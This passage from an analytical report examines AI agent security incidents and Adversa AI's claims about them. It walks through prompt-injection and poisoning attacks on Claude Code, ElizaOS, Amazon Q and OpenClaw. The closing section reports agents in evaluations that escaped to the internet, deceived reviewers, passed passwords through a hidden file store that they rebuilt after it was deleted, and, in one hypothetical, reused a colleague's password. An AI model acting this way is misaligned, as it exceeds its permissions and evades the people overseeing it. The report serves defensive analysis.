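| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability. In October 2025 it had fixed a flaw that let servers start before the developer answered the prompt. Anthropic considers a developer who says yes to have consented to everything in the project's configuration, including the servers. This position is reasonable, since people who trust a project will often run its code anyway.

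Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the line there, but says, with good evidence, that developers do not know what they are agreeing to. Older versions of Claude Code warned that a project could run code through MCP and offered to open it with MCP switched off. Version 2.1 removed both the warning and the option. The new prompt mentions executing files "here", although the program can reach files anywhere on the machine. Claude Code also shows a red warning, with "No, exit" as the default, if a project tries to turn off permission checks for Claude's own tools. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different surfaces and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence. That does not explain why it removed the older warning, which would be easy to restore.

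Anthropic's argument is weakest for build servers, which automatically test changes that people propose to a project. Claude Code shows no prompt there because nobody is present to answer it. A stranger could propose a change containing a malicious configuration file, which would run the stranger's program with access to the server's secrets. Adversa showed this on its own test project by stealing a secret it had planted. In SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis*, Polyakov called developers of widely used tools "a realistic prime target", because an attacker who gets into their build process may also reach their users.

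Companies can block the attack on developers' machines with centrally managed settings that a project cannot override. In *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Polyakov told Help Net Security that he had not often seen companies do so. Adversa also advises against running Claude Code automatically on changes from strangers.

Adversa AI seems to have published TrustFall without first telling Google, Cursor or GitHub, which make the other three agents, although its GitHub page says it reports every finding to the affected vendor before publishing. According to the TrustFall report, Adversa tested those agents only after Anthropic had replied, and then decided that one cannot disclose "a convention" to a vendor. The firm later added references to SymJack and to DeepJack, an attack through Cursor's window for installing MCP servers, but the report still lists no fix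 for TrustFall from Anthropic.

### What has changed since the ranking

CoSAI's January 2026 white paper on MCP security covers nearly 40 threats. Adversa says it co-led the work, and Adversa AI's *Model context protocol (MCP) risks* summarises the recommendations, several of which address complaints in the Top 25. The white paper recommends that companies allow only approved servers and pin each one to a version they have checked, which makes a rug pull harder. It also recommends restricting what each server may do for each user, which helps against the confused deputy. Other recommendations include strict input checks, server isolation, and security prompts that are clear without tiring people out. Developers can still build a working MCP server without following this advice.

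The protocol has improved most in how clients log in. According to MCP Playground, a 2026 revision brings MCP closer to established login standards and requires clients to check which login service sent a response. This check stops a malicious service from posing as a trusted one, though most custom clients do not yet make it. The revision does not solve the confused deputy problem, because the server must still check whose token it is using. It also does not affect tool poisoning. As Shaikh and Montaruli describe the protocol, a tool's description is still free text with no limits on length or content, so a tool that adds numbers can still come with instructions about the user's email.

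## What do Adversa's lists of incidents show about real attacks?

Adversa's lists show that AI agents can cause real losses, but they don't show how often attackers succeed. The firm published a report on AI security incidents in July 2025 and regularly publishes digests of security news. First-hand accounts of five cases in the report confirm only one theft from an outside victim, and the thief seems to have got in through a control panel.

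### How many incidents did Adversa count?

Adversa AI's *Top AI Security Incidents* (2025) covers 2023 to 2025. Adversa says that prompt injection caused 35.3% of the incidents, that 70.6% involved generative AI, and that agents caused the most serious harm. It also says that incidents have "more than doubled since 2024".

These percentages come from very few cases. Adversa AI promised 17 case studies in its announcement, but the report's page mentions 16. Only 17 fits the figures, because 6 / 17 is 35.3% and 12 / 17 is 70.6%, while no whole number out of 16 gives either result. Prompt injection therefore accounts for six cases, and moving one of them to another category would cut its share to 29%.

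Even if the 17 incidents were a random sample, the true share caused by prompt injection could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 59%. This is the 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 17, calculated by the Wilson method, which suits small samples. Adversa's sample was not random, and the interval does not account for that. The firm chose from incidents that had become public, and a chatbot that offers a car for a dollar gets into the news more easily than a theft that the victim keeps quiet.

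A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of agents in use or the number of attempted attacks, and Adversa gives neither. The claim about growth lacks one too. If incidents doubled while companies tripled their use of AI, the risk per system would have fallen. Journalists and researchers were also looking harder for AI incidents by 2025, so they would have found more even if the number of incidents had not risen. With 17 cases over three years, "more than doubled" could mean a rise from four to nine.

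*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, gives a larger number, but it counts disclosed software flaws rather than incidents. The paper found 2,130 AI-related entries for 2025 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, 34.6% more than the year before. That number is much firmer than Adversa's, although attackers may never have used most of the flaws.

### Did simple prompts cost $100,000?

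Adversa says that "basic prompt injections" caused losses of over $100,000 "across platforms like ElizaOS, AiXBT, and Chevrolet". Nearly all of those losses came from AiXBT, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets and had its own wallet. On 18 March 2025 it sent about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000, to an attacker.

The attacker may not have tricked the model. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the bot's maintainer called the theft a "dashboard access hack" and said it was "not a result of agent manipulation". The Block thought the attacker had probably coaxed the bot through social media posts, but nobody had yet published a technical explanation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* alleges that the attacker broke into the bot's dashboard at two in the morning and queued two prompts telling it to transfer the money, which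 would explain both versions.

If so, the attacker used prompts but sent them through the owner's own controls, so even a model that ignored every stranger would have followed them. Better access security on the dashboard would have prevented the theft, and a cap on transfers would have limited it. However, the maintainer had a reason to defend the bot, since traders had to hold its tokens to use the service, so the question remains open.

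The ElizaOS case was a research demonstration. ElizaOS is software for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. For *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) connected their own bot to an X account and a wallet. They replied to one of its posts, asking it to send 0.001 ether to "my other account". The bot did so on a test network, where the currency is worthless, and then sent real funds on the main Ethereum network. If the amount was the same, it was worth about two dollars.

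No outsider lost anything, but any stranger could have written that reply. Patlan and colleagues estimate that ElizaOS bots manage over $25 million in assets. They stopped the simple attack by marking outside text as untrusted, but this did not stop a version that planted instructions in the bot's memory.

The Chevrolet case involved a chatbot with no power to sell anything. In December 2023, Chris Bakke used direct prompt injection on the sales chatbot of a dealership in Watsonville, California, telling it to agree with whatever the customer said and to call every answer legally binding. He then offered a dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. Upworthy's *Prankster tricks a GM chatbot* (2023) reports that the dealership did not honour the deal. Landymore adds in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1* that the offer was not legally binding.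 The dealership would have lost about $76,000 if it had handed over the car.

The chatbot's supplier, Fullpath, presented the episode as a success. Its chief executive, Horwitz (2023), wrote in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* that 99% of 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things had failed. By that count about 30 worked, and one of them embarrassed the dealership around the world.

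Adversa's claim about losses from simple prompts therefore rests on one theft with a disputed cause. But the comparison between AiXBT and the Chevrolet chatbot does support Polyakov's main argument. A person would have had to hand over the car, and nobody did, whereas AiXBT sent the money itself in an irreversible blockchain payment.

### Amazon Q and Asana

Someone did attack Amazon Q, a coding agent. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

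JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the code started Amazon's command-line agent with a malicious prompt. The prompt, published in 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, told the agent to return the computer to "a near-factory state" and delete cloud resources. If the attack had worked, a developer could have lost the files on their machine and any servers and databases they had permission to delete.

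None of this happened. AWS found that a syntax error had kept the code from running, and said that no customer's systems had changed. SC Media quotes the hacker as saying the wiper was "designed to be defective" to expose Amazon's poor security. That may be true, or it may be an excuse for a mistake. The model never received the prompt, so the case is no evidence of how it would have responded. An intruder who can add code to an extension could also delete files more reliably with ordinary code than with a prompt. The main failure was in how Amazon controlled its releases.

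The Asana case was a software fault. On 1 May 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server that let AI assistants read customers' data. Adversa AI's *Asana AI Incident* describes the error as a confused deputy problem, in which the server did not recheck which organisation a stored result belonged to, so one company's assistant could receive another's data. Asana found the bug on 4 June and took the server offline. The bug affected roughly 1,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

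UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's statement that the exposure was not the result of "a hack or malicious activity", and reports no sign that customers had viewed each other's data. Adversa also says there was "zero evidence of exploitation", but it estimates the cost of repair at $7.5 million, based on industry averages for similar incidents. That works out at $7,500 for each affected organisation, and nobody has shown that Asana or its customers spent close to that much.

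| Case | Agent? | Outside attacker? | Prompt injection? | Confirmed loss | Supports the claim of $100,000 lost to simple prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiXBT | Yes | Yes | Disputed; prompts reportedly came through the dashboard | About $100,000 | The amount, but not clearly the cause |
| ElizaOS | Yes | No, researchers | Yes | None to outsiders | No |
| Chevrolet | No, a chatbot | Yes, a prankster | Yes | None | No |
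| Amazon Q | Yes | Yes | Attempted, but the code never ran | None | No |
| Asana | AI assistants connected through MCP | No | No | No confirmed misuse of data | No |

Adversa's announcement describes the report's subject as "AI cybercrime, right now". Of these five cases, that description fits AiXBT and perhaps Amazon Q.

### The weekly and monthly digests

Adversa's digests have a similar problem with labels. Its weekly "Towards Secure AI" posts summarised recent news and gave advice on how to respond. The last one in Adversa's index of posts is from August 2025. After that, the firm published only monthly digests.

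Adversa AI's *Towards Secure AI Week 30* (4 August 2025), for example, refers to "this week's AI security incidents" in its introduction and then lists seven items. Only the item about Amazon Q describes a real attack on an AI product. Three others are demonstrations by security companies. Pangea hid instructions in text that looked like a legal disclaimer, and Google's coding agent then classified a malicious program as a harmless calculator. Lasso Security put instructions in a helpdesk ticket, which made an agent copy private email to a public page. LayerX showed that a browser extension could insert prompts into ChatGPT and Gemini.

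The remaining items are a guide to securing agents, a Trend Micro report that covers flaws found in a hacking contest, and a story about a decoy server. The decoy caught a real criminal, but the AI was the trap rather than the victim. The advice on two of the seven items includes using Adversa's own testing product.

The monthly MCP digests began in spring 2025 as reading lists of articles, papers and tools. By July, Adversa AI's *MCP Security Digest* (2025) had separate headings for attacks and incidents. The entries listed under attacks were mostly newly disclosed flaws. One was in a WordPress plugin and "affected" 100,000 sites, meaning that the sites used the plugin, not that attackers had entered them. The only entry listed under incidents was Asana's bug.

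The labels can also hide a real threat. The November edition of Adversa AI's *Top MCP Security Resources* (2025) has four items under "Attack", mainly security advisories and the results of an automated scan. But its items under "Article" include the discovery of the first malicious MCP server on npm, a site where developers download software packages.

The summaries also omit important details. Hasan and colleagues found tool poisoning in 5.5% of the small sample of servers they scanned for it, but the July edition applied that figure to their whole collection.

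The digests are still useful to people who run these systems. Developers could learn from the July edition that MCP Inspector, a testing tool from Anthropic, let attackers run code on developers' machines, and that version 0.14.1 fixed it. They can use that information whether or not criminals had already exploited the flaw, but anyone who counts the entries to measure how common attacks are needs to know which flaws were exploited.

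### Real and demonstrated attacks on OpenClaw

Researchers had much more to investigate with OpenClaw, the agent that Adversa's SecureClaw is meant to protect. In February 2026, MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, published four OpenClaw cases from the previous two weeks.

One security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, read stored passwords and keys, and took control of the environment an agent ran in. Others uploaded a poisoned "skill", an add-on for the agent, to a public registry. A separate flaw let an attacker take over a computer when its user clicked a link. The security company HiddenLayer used a web page to plant lasting instructions in an agent, which then followed further commands from a remote server.

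Security researchers found or demonstrated all four cases. MITRE also rated how far each technique had progressed, marking most as "Demonstrated" and only a few, including attacks through third-party skills, as "Realized". But Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* (2026) calls the four "confirmed attack cases" and says that "these attacks are happening now". Part of its evidence is that the poisoned skill was downloaded 4,000 times in an hour. That skill was the researchers' proof of concept, and they had exploited flaws in the registry to make it seem trustworthy.

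Adversa has better evidence in the same article. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, criminals published skills with names close to those of popular ones. Users who installed the wrong skill got malware that stole their passwords and keys. Adversa lists this under the same MITRE case number as the researchers' poisoned skill, so a crime and a demonstration look like one event. Adversa describes the malware as ordinary program code that read a file and sent it away, so the criminals did not need to manipulate the model. Checking skills before installation would do more to stop this kind of attack than training the model to resist prompt injection.

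### Failures without an attacker

Some of the most serious agent failures of 2026 had no outside attacker. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), the September edition of its monthly review, opens with two of them. Adversa classified only these two of the 37 entries as incidents, using the word much more strictly than in its 2025 posts.

The first happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute noticed unusual data transfers, reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Agents had tried to add malicious code to public software projects, used fake identities to persuade human reviewers, and aimed prompt injections at other AI systems. All the attempts failed, and the institute contained the problem in under an hour. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safety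 filters, so these figures don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

OpenAI disclosed the second incident at the Black Hat security conference in August. During an evaluation, its agents received tasks they could not complete. The agents got onto the internet through server-side request forgery, a kind of attack Adversa credits Polyakov with co-inventing. They also used a shared file store as a message board, where separate runs exchanged passwords and attack programs. When staff deleted the board, the agents built another.

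A list of attacks tends to miss such failures because it starts with an attacker and a victim. Suppose the office worker tells her assistant to send a contract by noon, but the assistant lacks permission to open the folder. It finds a colleague's password in an old email, logs in as him and sends the contract. The customer gets it on time, and unless somebody checks the login records, nobody has a reason to report an incident. Filters that look for malicious instructions would miss such failures too, because there are none to find. Limits on access still help, because they apply whatever the agent's reason for acting.
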